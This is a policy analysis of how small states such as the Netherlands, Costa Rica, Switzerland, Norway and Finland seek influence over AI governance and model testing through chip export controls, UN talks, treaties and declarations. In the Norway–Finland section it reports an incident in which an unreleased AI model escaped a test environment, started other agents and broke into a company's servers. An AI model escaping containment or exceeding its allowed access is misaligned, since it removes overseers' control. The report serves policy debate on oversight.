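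The Netherlands has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of American chip-making equipment to China and pressed the Dutch and the Japanese to do the same, since Chinese factories could otherwise buy from them. From September 2023 the Dutch required licences for ASML's newer deep ultraviolet machines, but not for two slightly older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

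That October the United States restricted those two models itself. American export rules normally cover a foreign product going to China only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. The new rule cut that threshold to zero for these machines when they were going to factories that make advanced chips, so even one small controlled American part meant ASML had to ask Washington for permission to send a Dutch machine there. But the rule exempted countries that had their own export controls on the machines.

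The Dutch used the exception. On 6 September 2024 the trade minister, Reinette Klever, cited growing security risks and announced that ASML would need a Dutch licence for both models from the next day. ASML called the requirement a technical change and expected no effect on its financial results, unsurprisingly, since it had already needed American permission for the most sensitive sales.

Within two days, China's commerce ministry expressed dissatisfaction, accused the United States of coercing its allies and urged the Netherlands not to abuse export controls. It announced no retaliation. That December the United States extended its rules on foreign equipment again but exempted the Netherlands and Japan.

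By cooperating, the Dutch could judge licence applications themselves, including those from Chinese factories that make ordinary chips, and they avoided the next round of American rules. But they could choose only who would run the restriction. If they had refused, sales to advanced factories would still have needed a licence from Washington.

### Pressure from both sides

The exemption did not settle the matter for long, because in April 2026 members of Congress proposed the MATCH Act, which would let the United States stop ASML from selling and servicing its less advanced machines in China. Gore-Langton puts these machines at about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue for the year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The ban on servicing may be more serious than the ban on sales, because the machines need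 spare parts and engineers, and Chinese factories that supply much of the world could stop without them.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the Pax Silica declaration on a trip to Washington made mainly to argue against this bill. He told the Americans that cooperation had to be voluntary and equal, according to Phoenix TV's *荷兰正式加入美方主导的所谓“硅和平”机制* (2026). The cabinet hoped that looking like a reliable partner would persuade Congress that the existing controls were enough.

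It does not seem to have worked. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, released late on 8 December, includes the ASML bill. Both chambers still had to vote. That same day, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) had reported that the ASML bill could be delayed until the next year.

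The United States allows itself more freedom on export controls than it wants to give the Dutch. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, quoted in CEPA's *Pax Silica*, describes the US approach as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." The US has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China for a 25% fee while asking partners to coordinate their controls.

China has shown that it can hurt the Netherlands too. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, and within weeks carmakers around the world were running short. The Dutch government suspended its order that November. Nexperia's chips are cheap and simple compared with those that need an ASML machine, but they gave China leverage because carmakers can't finish a car without them.

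Taiwan's experience is similar. In 2025 the American commerce secretary suggested that American factories should make half of the chips the United States needs, and Taiwan rejected the idea. In a January 2026 trade deal, Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Taiwan kept its most advanced production at home for now, but every new factory in Arizona makes the United States slightly less dependent on the island.

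Taiwan has itself tried to use chips as leverage. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which was trying to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital. It suspended the limits two days later, when South Africa agreed to talk. Taiwan got a quick result, but only a promise of talks, and from a country that could do little to retaliate.

The Netherlands and Taiwan each control a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, so Washington listens to them when it would not listen to Estonia. That control also gives the United States and China a reason to pressure them, and it has led to pressure more often than it has given them choices, mainly because they can't credibly threaten to stop selling. If they did stop, ASML and TSMC would lose their best customers, ASML could lose its American parts, and Taiwan would risk the American support that protects it from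 China.

### Acting together or aligning with Washington

Brookings argues that middle powers can keep meaningful technological agency by acting collectively. The supply chain offers some support for this, because the United States needs Dutch lithography, German mirrors, Japanese chemicals, Korean memory and Taiwanese fabrication. Washington could pressure any one supplier by offering the others better terms, but it would struggle to replace all five. If the five agreed to accept new controls only together, the United States would risk much more by threatening ASML.

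The case for alignment is that this coalition is unlikely to form and that countries need American technology now. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their security, and all five suppliers profit from its AI boom. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, concedes that critics call the partnership non-binding and unfocused but still thinks it better placed than the alternatives. Signatories will also receive "concierge" services for buying American AI products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*.

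However, alignment has brought too little access to support this argument. Britain signed Pax Silica on the first day, yet in September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers for a time. The UAE obtained advanced American chips, but Washington approved sales to G42 in November 2025, before the UAE had signed Pax Silica. The approval looks like the result of a bilateral bargain involving a great deal of Gulf money, which most small states can't copy. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the initiative sorts partners into allies, which help build the technology, and clients, which may buy it on American terms. A small state with no company vital to the supply chain can expect to be a client, even if it is loyal to Washington.

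Brookings's case is not proven either. The EU and the Netherlands coordinated their signatures in June, a modest form of collective action, but there is no sign that they obtained anything in return. The countries that control the hardest-to-replace parts of the supply chain already meet as a group in Pax Silica, but the United States convenes it. To bargain with Washington, they would first need to agree on their demands elsewhere, perhaps through the EU together with Japan and South Korea.

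### No concession on AI safety

There is no documented case of a state using its place in the chip supply chain to win a concession on AI safety, model testing or access to models. Governments may have raised these issues in private, but the Dutch talks in Washington were about ASML's sales, and Taiwan bargained over tariffs, investment and its own security.

The nearest candidate is the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, which the Netherlands signed along with eight other governments and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the developers committed to disclosing their models' known risks and, "where appropriate", supporting tests by independent evaluators. This is more useful to a Dutch testing body than anything in Pax Silica. But the text does not mention chips, and Sierra Leone, which has no lithography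 machines to offer, signed the same document, so the Netherlands apparently did not need ASML to get this commitment and did not get a stronger one because of it.

The only visible link between Pax Silica and AI rules favours the American position. In the June statement, 35 countries endorsed light regulation as part of a package on supply and investment. Opponents of mandatory testing may now cite that statement against a small signatory that wants it.

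The Dutch could still ask that, if the United States restricts a model again, designated testing bodies in partner countries keep their access under agreed security rules. This request might succeed, while a broader demand to test every frontier model would probably fail because it would touch on what the US government regards as its own security. The narrower request would make the declaration's existing promise of access for "trusted partners" more specific and require little of the United States. The Netherlands has the most bargaining power before it signs the San Francisco declaration, while the US government still wants ASML's home country among the signatories.

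## Switzerland, Costa Rica and Estonia as hosts and chairs

Officials from Costa Rica, Estonia and Switzerland have run AI negotiations that included much larger countries, whereas the Dutch had to decide whether to sign declarations presented by an American-led group. A chair needs a few good diplomats but doesn't need a domestic AI industry. The work has given all three countries some influence over texts and agendas, but so far very little over how anyone tests AI models.

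### What a chair controls

The chair usually writes the first draft. Suppose a draft declaration includes a sentence asking developers to test their models in every language they sell them in. A government that dislikes the sentence has to object, which uses up goodwill it may want for something else. If the draft leaves the sentence out, its supporters have to propose it and persuade everyone else. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times* says that the co-chairs of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance wrote the "zero draft" of its themes and structure, and that they reported it was well received. Their choice of themes was limited, because the themes on the United Nations page for the meeting follow numbered paragraphs of a resolution that governments had already adopted.

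Chairs also control the order of business, and whatever comes last may get no discussion. Three-minute statements from 163 delegations would take more than eight hours, most of the working time in a two-day meeting. The Dialogue's co-chairs could also distribute visible roles. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported that they invited governments and other participants to apply to lead the four thematic discussions.

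Summits are by invitation, unlike UN meetings, which every member state may attend. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions when it hosted the G7 in 2026. Each of those countries has more than fifty million people. A small state may wait a long time to be invited, which is one reason to host.

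Finally, chairs often write the summary and publish it in their own name, so no government can veto a sentence. They have more freedom over this text than any other, but it is also the easiest for others to ignore because no government has agreed to it.

### Costa Rica and the UN resolution

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it, but the compact described each in only a few lines. In 2025 the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on how the panel and the dialogue would work, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution by consensus on 26 August.

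The compact called for a panel with balanced geographical representation. The resolution specified 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. This limit may be the most valuable provision in the text for a country like Costa Rica, because it means the United States and China can together hold at most four of the 40 seats, although they employ a far larger share of the world's leading AI researchers.

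Other parts of the resolution reflect concessions made to reach consensus. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and the resolution excludes military AI from the work of both bodies. The panel assesses existing research and has no right to examine a company's model. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) call the Dialogue a "non-negotiating format" in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

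Costa Rica helped write the text, but it is unclear from the resolution which choices came from Costa Rica, Spain or another delegation. The compact had already settled the largest question, whether the two bodies should exist. A different pair of ambassadors would probably also have produced a panel and a dialogue, though the panel might have had a different size or a weaker limit on nationality.

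The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The Assembly appointed them anyway, by 117 votes to 2. A great power cannot stop a body of this kind from starting work by opposing it when the rules allow a vote.

The panel, co-chaired by the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, presented its first report in July 2026. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Small states with no testers of their own now have a regular scientific assessment that does not come from a company or the US government, though it relies on the evidence that companies and better-equipped institutes choose to publish.

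### What the first Dialogue produced

On 31 October 2025 the president of the General Assembly appointed Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador to chair the first Dialogue. Estonia's reputation in cyber security may have helped it get the job. El Salvador is also small, with about six million people, but V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy in recent years. According to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Tammsaar said before the meeting that he hoped it would spark "AI's San Francisco moment". Governments signed the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945.

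The Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it relied on voluntary contributions and existing staff. Two UN agencies, ITU and UNESCO, provided a joint secretariat. In the closing session, recorded in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Tammsaar thanked three members of his team for 249 days of work, the exact time from his appointment to the end of the meeting. López described both countries' missions as quite small. The main burden on Estonia was probably the time of a few diplomats who could have been working on something else.

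More than 3,000 people came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 118 countries that had no part in the main earlier international initiatives on AI. Since the UN has 193 members, more than 80 of those 118 must have sent a delegation to Geneva, which was a real gain in participation.

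The co-chairs' summary lists four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds promise for development, if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build capacity as well as getting access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries benefit, and closing them takes sustained investment.
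- Governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work together.

Hardly any government would object to these four points, and none of them mentions testing models. Tammsaar's closing speech had been more specific. He said the panel had found that many countries cannot test or audit AI systems, and that the session on safety had discussed a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards. He said there were already plenty of principles, but "practical mechanisms" were missing.

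The meeting also launched an improved version of a UN website where governments can look up training, fellowships and other help with AI. The website covers 623 initiatives for building AI capacity across 66 UN bodies, but only 87 of the initiatives involve more than one body. A ministry in a small country might find the website more useful than the summary, though the UN agencies had started it before the Dialogue.

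The Global Network Initiative, which promotes human rights in the technology industry, complains in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that participants seldom examined the role of frontier AI companies in a way that made clear who was responsible for what. It also found that warfare and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the discussions. The resolution explains why warfare was largely missing, but the chairs had more freedom to press the companies.

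### The New York proposal as a benchmark

In January, Camelli and de Mooij had suggested a far more ambitious plan, in which governments would use the first two Dialogues to build a "roadmap" with six annexes. Regulators and the scientific panel would jointly write the first annex, a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework. It would set out a common approach to testing the most capable models, shared risk categories, thresholds above which developers must disclose information, and minimum transparency requirements.

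Shared categories and a common report format would appeal to Estonian or Costa Rican officials because a country that cannot test a new model could still understand another country's results. At present, one institute might call a model "high risk" because it can find flaws in software, while another might use the same term for a model that gives bad medical advice.

The Dialogue fell well short of the paper's proposal. Under the paper's timetable, the July meeting would have agreed only on the roadmap's outline, leaving governments to negotiate the annexes later, but the meeting did not get that far. The comparison is a little unfair to the chairs, because the plan depended on turning a forum that may not negotiate into the first stage of a negotiation, and Estonia and El Salvador had no authority to do that. The framework would also have needed the developers' cooperation, as Camelli and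 de Mooij acknowledge.

The chairs could still have taken two further steps within their powers without binding any government. They could have made comparable testing one of the main points in their summary and invited the scientific panel to draft common categories of risk.

During the Dialogue, Costa Rica proposed what it called "minimal viable interoperability", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Before the 2027 meeting, governments would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, a common way to report incidents, and methods for evaluating AI in several languages. They would also prepare to recognise each other's tests and audits. A hospital in San José could then buy a chatbot that a laboratory in Madrid had tested in Spanish, and would need to retest only its answers about Costa Rican medicines and emergency services.

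Costa Rica made this proposal as an ordinary participant. When its ambassador was leading the talks in 2025, she could hardly have pressed such a specific plan without seeming to favour her own government. Norway instead paid for the New York University paper. A grant to a research centre costs little, and this one let a detailed evaluation plan reach delegations without a Norwegian diplomat having to defend every detail.

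The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people. South Korea belongs to the international evaluation network, so the chairs will have ready access to expert advice on testing. They also have a stronger mandate. Under the 2025 resolution, they are to consult governments and seek common understandings on priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. If Costa Rica wants its plan in a text that governments have agreed to, the second Dialogue is the obvious place to try.

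### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU and can produce binding treaties. Thomas Schneider, an ambassador at Switzerland's communications office, chaired the committee that drafted the Council's convention on AI. The EU and 11 non-member countries also took part, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Costa Rica was another of the 11. The Council adopted the text in May 2024.

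According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the convention covers AI systems from design to retirement, and the duties grow with the risk. If a welfare office used AI to flag suspected fraud, its government would have to ensure that someone assesses beforehand whom the system could harm, reduces those risks and keeps watching for new ones. The office would need records good enough for a claimant to challenge a decision, and the claimant would need somewhere to complain. The government would also have to set up effective oversight of compliance.

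One clause of the convention calls for testing, "where appropriate", before a system's first use and again after any significant change. National testing bodies could cite this clause when they ask for funding. But each government decides how much testing is appropriate, and the clause does not specify which tests to run. The convention exempts activities that protect national security, and it mostly excludes research and development unless someone tests or uses the system in a way that could affect people's rights.

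The hardest dispute was over whether the convention should cover private companies. The United States wanted it to bind governments and let each country choose whether to extend it to business. The EU and human rights groups wanted companies covered too, because companies build and run most AI systems. A chair's control over who takes part in negotiations evidently has limits when a great power threatens to leave. In early 2023, at the Americans' request, the committee moved the drafting into a smaller group open only to potential parties. This excluded civil society organisations from the drafting, though they remained observers of the full committee.

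The final text obliges every party to deal with the risks from private companies but lets each one choose how. A party can apply the convention's principles and duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists differing declarations. Norway will apply the principles and duties to companies, as will the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. A job applicant rejected by a company's AI system could therefore have quite different rights in Oslo and Kyiv, even if both countries follow the convention.

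By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention is not in force because it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more parties must ratify, including at least three members. If four countries met these conditions on 15 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May, the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period.

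Switzerland signed in March 2025 but has not ratified the treaty that a Swiss official steered to completion. Costa Rica has not signed. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified either. It got the flexible wording on companies but is not yet bound by the treaty. Britain, Canada and Japan also signed, and the best defence of the compromise is that a stricter text might have lost them. Even if that is true, none of the three has ratified, so the looser clause has so far secured signatures but no binding commitments from them.

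### Switzerland's plans for the Geneva summit

The next AI summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It is the fifth in a series that began in Britain in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after it, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). These summits can have lasting results, such as the international evaluation network that came out of the Seoul summit.

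Switzerland's description of its 2027 AI summit in Geneva has become more general since February 2026. President Guy Parmelin said then that the meeting would focus on AI and international law, and urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers do not control the rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. In July, Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, said Switzerland wanted developing countries to take part and AI governance to work in practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

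By August the theme was "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for everyone, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. It does not mention international law. Almost any government or company could support the new theme, which helps a host that wants full attendance.

The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. She ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, and has long experience of persuading governments to fund shared scientific equipment. Before the summit, a series of events called Road to Geneva will collect ideas from governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. The main event should cost around 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out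 strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results. The cost is a small fraction of what Canada or Singapore has set aside for a testing institute, though an institute operates for longer than a two-day summit.

Evaluation is not among the stated priorities, although "safe use" could include it. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) draws on a round table and 52 substantive written submissions, many of which asked for compatible approaches to safety evaluation across countries. Contributors were tired of summits that end in declarations and wanted a few products that other countries could reuse, such as audit templates and pilot projects. But the report's main takeaways do not include safety evaluation, and the contributors were volunteers, so their views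 may not be typical.

Switzerland can offer testers Apertus, a language model from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre that comes with its training data and methods as well as its weights. Testers can check whether their questions were in that data, which they cannot do with most open-weight models. Before the summit, institutes in ten countries could run the same set of questions on Apertus in their own languages and present the differences in Geneva. This would show whether ten institutes that follow the same instructions get comparable results, though it would reveal little about the most dangerous models because Apertus is far from the frontier. Switzerland could arrange the exercise without anyone's permission.

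### How far neutrality helps

Contributors to the Zurich report named neutrality as one of Switzerland's main assets, but some preferred the term "structural credibility", which a country earns through dependable institutions such as its financial regulator. Their preference is reasonable because neutrality depends on what others think of it, and Russia stopped regarding Switzerland as neutral after it adopted the EU's sanctions in 2022. An offended government would find it harder to dismiss a record of running meetings fairly and preventing sponsors from influencing the agenda.

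Small states get to chair international talks because other countries trust them, but that trust gives a great power no reason to accept a rule that would hurt its interests, as with Singapore's meetings. In September 2025 the White House's science adviser told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. At the Paris summit earlier that year, the United States and Britain had refused to sign the host's declaration, even though it was not binding.

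A host that fears countries will again refuse to sign can weaken its text until they all agree to it, but that approach has a poor record. Negotiators of both the AI convention and the UN resolution made their concessions at the start and asked for nothing in return until later, by which time American policy had changed.

Switzerland could instead offer a general declaration for everyone and a short agreement on testing for the governments that want it. The agreement might cover common report formats, tests in languages with few speakers and faster warnings between institutes. None of this needs American or Chinese consent. Early access to frontier models would still depend on the developers, and in the Paris Declaration Anthropic and OpenAI promised to support independent evaluators only "where appropriate". In Geneva, Switzerland could ask them to replace that phrase with a list of testers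 and a date.

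## Norway and Finland's call for control of frontier AI

On 21 September 2026, at the start of the UN's yearly week of leaders' meetings, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a public appeal for control of frontier AI. They published their demands with the names of the leaders who already agreed and invited others to add theirs. They had no duty to keep every country involved, unlike the chair of international talks, who usually has to leave out anything that would make a great power leave. The full text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is about a page long.

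The call refers to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. It names no case, but one from July fits the description. Johansson (2026) describes it in *OpenAI-modell var på rømmen. Nå må Norge våkne på KI-sikkerhet*, an article written with the AI researcher Kristian Wold. OpenAI's researchers were testing an unreleased model's hacking skills, with its usual safeguards off, in an environment they thought was isolated. The model found a previously unknown flaw, reached machines with internet access and started a swarm of other models, which broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

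### The three demands

The signatories first ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. Only a government can make testing mandatory, since a company can drop its own rules whenever it likes, but the signatories do not promise to pass any laws. They also want qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks". This wording may be more useful, because testers could cite it to a developer that offers only the public product.

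The second demand is that governments and regional organisations coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". Under this demand, a Kenyan ministry should be able to find out whether a model is safe in Kiswahili without relying on the seller's claims. The text does not specify who would pay.

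Third, UN member states should build on existing mechanisms, such as the UN's Dialogue on AI, and "explore creating an international institution". This institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. For example, governments might agree that a model crosses a threshold if it can break into a hospital's network unaided. Testers would have to detect this ability, preferably before release, and report it to the institution, which would convene the governments. The signatories do not specify who would set the thresholds or what governments would do after meeting.

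Støre and Stubb went further in their own remarks than the joint text did. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Støre said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people stay in control. Stubb urged UN members to act to establish such international bodies, which goes beyond exploring the idea. The joint text does not ask anyone to slow down. According to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), AI companies disagreed that week over whether to slow down for safety. Many governments would probably have refused to sign a text that took a side.

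### Who signed and who stayed out

The official launch list has 22 leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The table sorts the countries by population and by V-Dem's classifications in recent years.

| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Under ten million people | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Norway | Bahrain, Singapore |
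| Over ten million people | Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, South Africa, Spain | Kazakhstan, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |

Of the 20 countries, ten are small by the population ceiling, five are not democracies, and only eight are both small and democratic. Among the five, Kenya is close to the threshold for a democracy, and Singapore scores higher in other ratings. The autocracies had little reason to refuse, because the text mentions international law but not democracy or human rights. Their signatures also make it harder for critics to dismiss the call as a European project, although 11 of the 20 countries are European, not counting Türkiye.

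Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the day after the launch, that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The American and Chinese absences matter most. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, which may explain why he didn't sign this one. France's absence made the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, and seven weeks later the French president hosted a separate declaration.

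Five of the ten members of the international evaluation network signed at launch: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU (through the Commission). Of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries, all but Sweden and Lithuania signed at launch.

More countries joined quickly. Stanciuc counted 21 on 22 September, and Perspektif counted 26 three days later. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) gives the latest dated figure, more than 30 by 13 October.

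This way of building a coalition partly avoids Keohane's dilemma, in which a group large enough to matter gives each small member almost no influence. Norway and Finland settled the wording before most of the others joined, so the thirtieth country could add its support without weakening the text. But a government that had no part in the drafting and gave up nothing to sign may not work very hard for the result.

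### From New York to Paris

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted about 50 leaders, AI executives and researchers, some in Paris and many by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among the participants. The meeting produced the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security.

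The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) contains the first list of signatories. It names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, and four research and civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation, LawZero. The next day, Government.nl listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies. The Japanese developer Sakana AI was missing. It may have withdrawn, or one of the lists may be wrong.

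The new declaration is clearly linked to the September call. Five of the first six governments had signed both. The Paris text lists the call among the efforts that "laid the groundwork", along with the G7's Hiroshima process, the companies' safety commitments at the Seoul summit, the G7 meeting in Évian and a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. Some phrasing is also similar. The September signatories wanted trusted evaluation for "countries across all regions", and the Paris signatories want evaluation methods to be accessible to "countries across different regions".

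One difference between the published copies may reflect how the text was drafted. Canada's copy lists the urgent priorities as transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification", a term from the September call's third demand, as does the Dutch copy. Canada seems to have posted its copy about an hour before the French posted theirs. Perhaps a delegation got the word added at the last moment and Canada published an older draft, but a copying error would explain the difference equally well.

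France would probably have held a similar meeting without the call. Macron had hosted an AI summit in 2025, and the G7 had already brought the heads of frontier AI companies to meet with its leaders at Évian, as Brookings recounts. The call is therefore more likely to have influenced the wording, the third of the five steps. Most of the other sources listed as groundwork came from larger countries.

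### The two texts clause by clause

| September call | Paris declaration | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release | Compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Weaker |
| Independent evaluation with sufficient access | Support for independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Weaker |
| Common standards | A common evaluation framework, a standard format for findings and a public repository | Stronger |
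| Shared reports of serious incidents | Rapid alerts and common ways of classifying incidents | More detailed |
| Scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in all regions | Methods and results that more countries can use and compare | Weaker |
| Exploring an international institution | Recognising the value of exploring a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents | Almost gone |
| Verification | One word in a list of priorities | Almost gone |
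| Convening states when a model crosses a threshold | Nothing | Gone |
| Human direction, oversight and control | Ways to shut models down, even during training | Stronger |
| Respect for international law | Nothing | Gone |

The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards, under the oversight of national authorities and with independent evaluation. If a country's authorities have not set or recognised any standards for frontier models, a company there has nothing to comply with. The American scheme for early government testing is voluntary, so the clause adds little for the two leading developers that signed, except where they sell in a stricter market such as the EU.

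The developers' promise on evaluators has even more loopholes. Their support applies only "where appropriate" and has to be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets one chosen firm test each model for a week before launch could keep doing only that, and refuse a Norwegian institute's request for a month, without breaking the promise. The September phrase about sufficient access would have given the institute wording to cite.

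The Paris text improves on the call in at least two places. First, policymakers, researchers and developers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. This could help an official in Tallinn who can't test a new model but wants to compare what three institutes found. But the clause has no deadline, and whoever runs a test seems free to decide which findings are too sensitive to share. It also doesn't require the publisher to name the model, a detail the evaluation network's joint tests left out.

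The second improvement is the commitment to shut models down, which covers training and internal use. The July break-in happened during a pre-release test, so a rule that only required such tests would not have prevented it. A working shutdown mechanism might have stopped the agents sooner. OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two companies involved in the break-in, both signed.

The declaration contains several points that are not in the September call. Governments commit to safe channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should settle who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. Legal responsibility matters a great deal to a small country because nearly any seriously harmful model will have come from abroad. Developers also acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", which is editing an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

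CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration is weak. This seems right, because the text has no penalties, no dates and no shared limit on how much risk is acceptable. The September call has none of these either, but its signatories named a body that might one day set such limits. In Paris, that idea was reduced to a possible mechanism for exchanging news of incidents.

### The developers that did not sign

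According to Stanciuc, Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. Amazon, xAI and China's large developers, such as Alibaba and Moonshot, are not on the published lists either.

The promise by ten companies to test frontier models carefully is less impressive than it looks, because those whose products are nowhere near the frontier give up very little by making it. OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models, and Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere train their own large language models. But Black Forest Labs is known for generating images and Synthesia for video presenters, while Hugging Face mostly hosts other people's models.

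The gaps are worst for open-weight models. Most of the strongest ones are Chinese, so the acknowledgement about abliteration comes largely from companies that don't make them. Google's absence also weakens the promise of comparable results, because an official choosing between the leading American models would find two developers' findings in the standard format and have to look elsewhere for the third's.

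Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic put their names to a promise that outsiders can quote back to them. In the September call, governments had only told companies what they wanted. Macron got the companies into the meeting, and the softer wording was probably their condition, though the published texts don't show who asked for what. Norway and Finland accepted this weaker text seven weeks after launching their own. That trade is reasonable if the companies now give more testers access, but Norway and Finland gained nothing from it if the companies carry on as before.

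### The British agreement

Three days later, on 12 November, the digital ministers of Britain and Norway, Kanishka Narayan and Torgeir Micaelsen, signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement offered a second chance to see what the call had changed. Britain had not signed the call at launch, and its AI Security Institute has far more experience of testing frontier models than any Norwegian body.

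The ministers agreed to explore cooperation in six areas, from computing infrastructure and defence to research policy. The most relevant area would link the British institute with AI Norway (KI Norge), the Norwegian government's small organisation for promoting and assessing AI. The two would share good practice on security, testing and evaluation, and knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced models. The two countries' cyber security agencies would take part.

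The statement does not mention the September call, mandatory testing or an international institution. The closest it comes is a plan to explore how "UK and Norwegian initiatives" could reinforce cooperation in international bodies. Britain might have agreed to this without the call, since the two governments had been strategic partners since 2024 and Norway can offer clean energy for computing. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and any cooperation depends on available resources.

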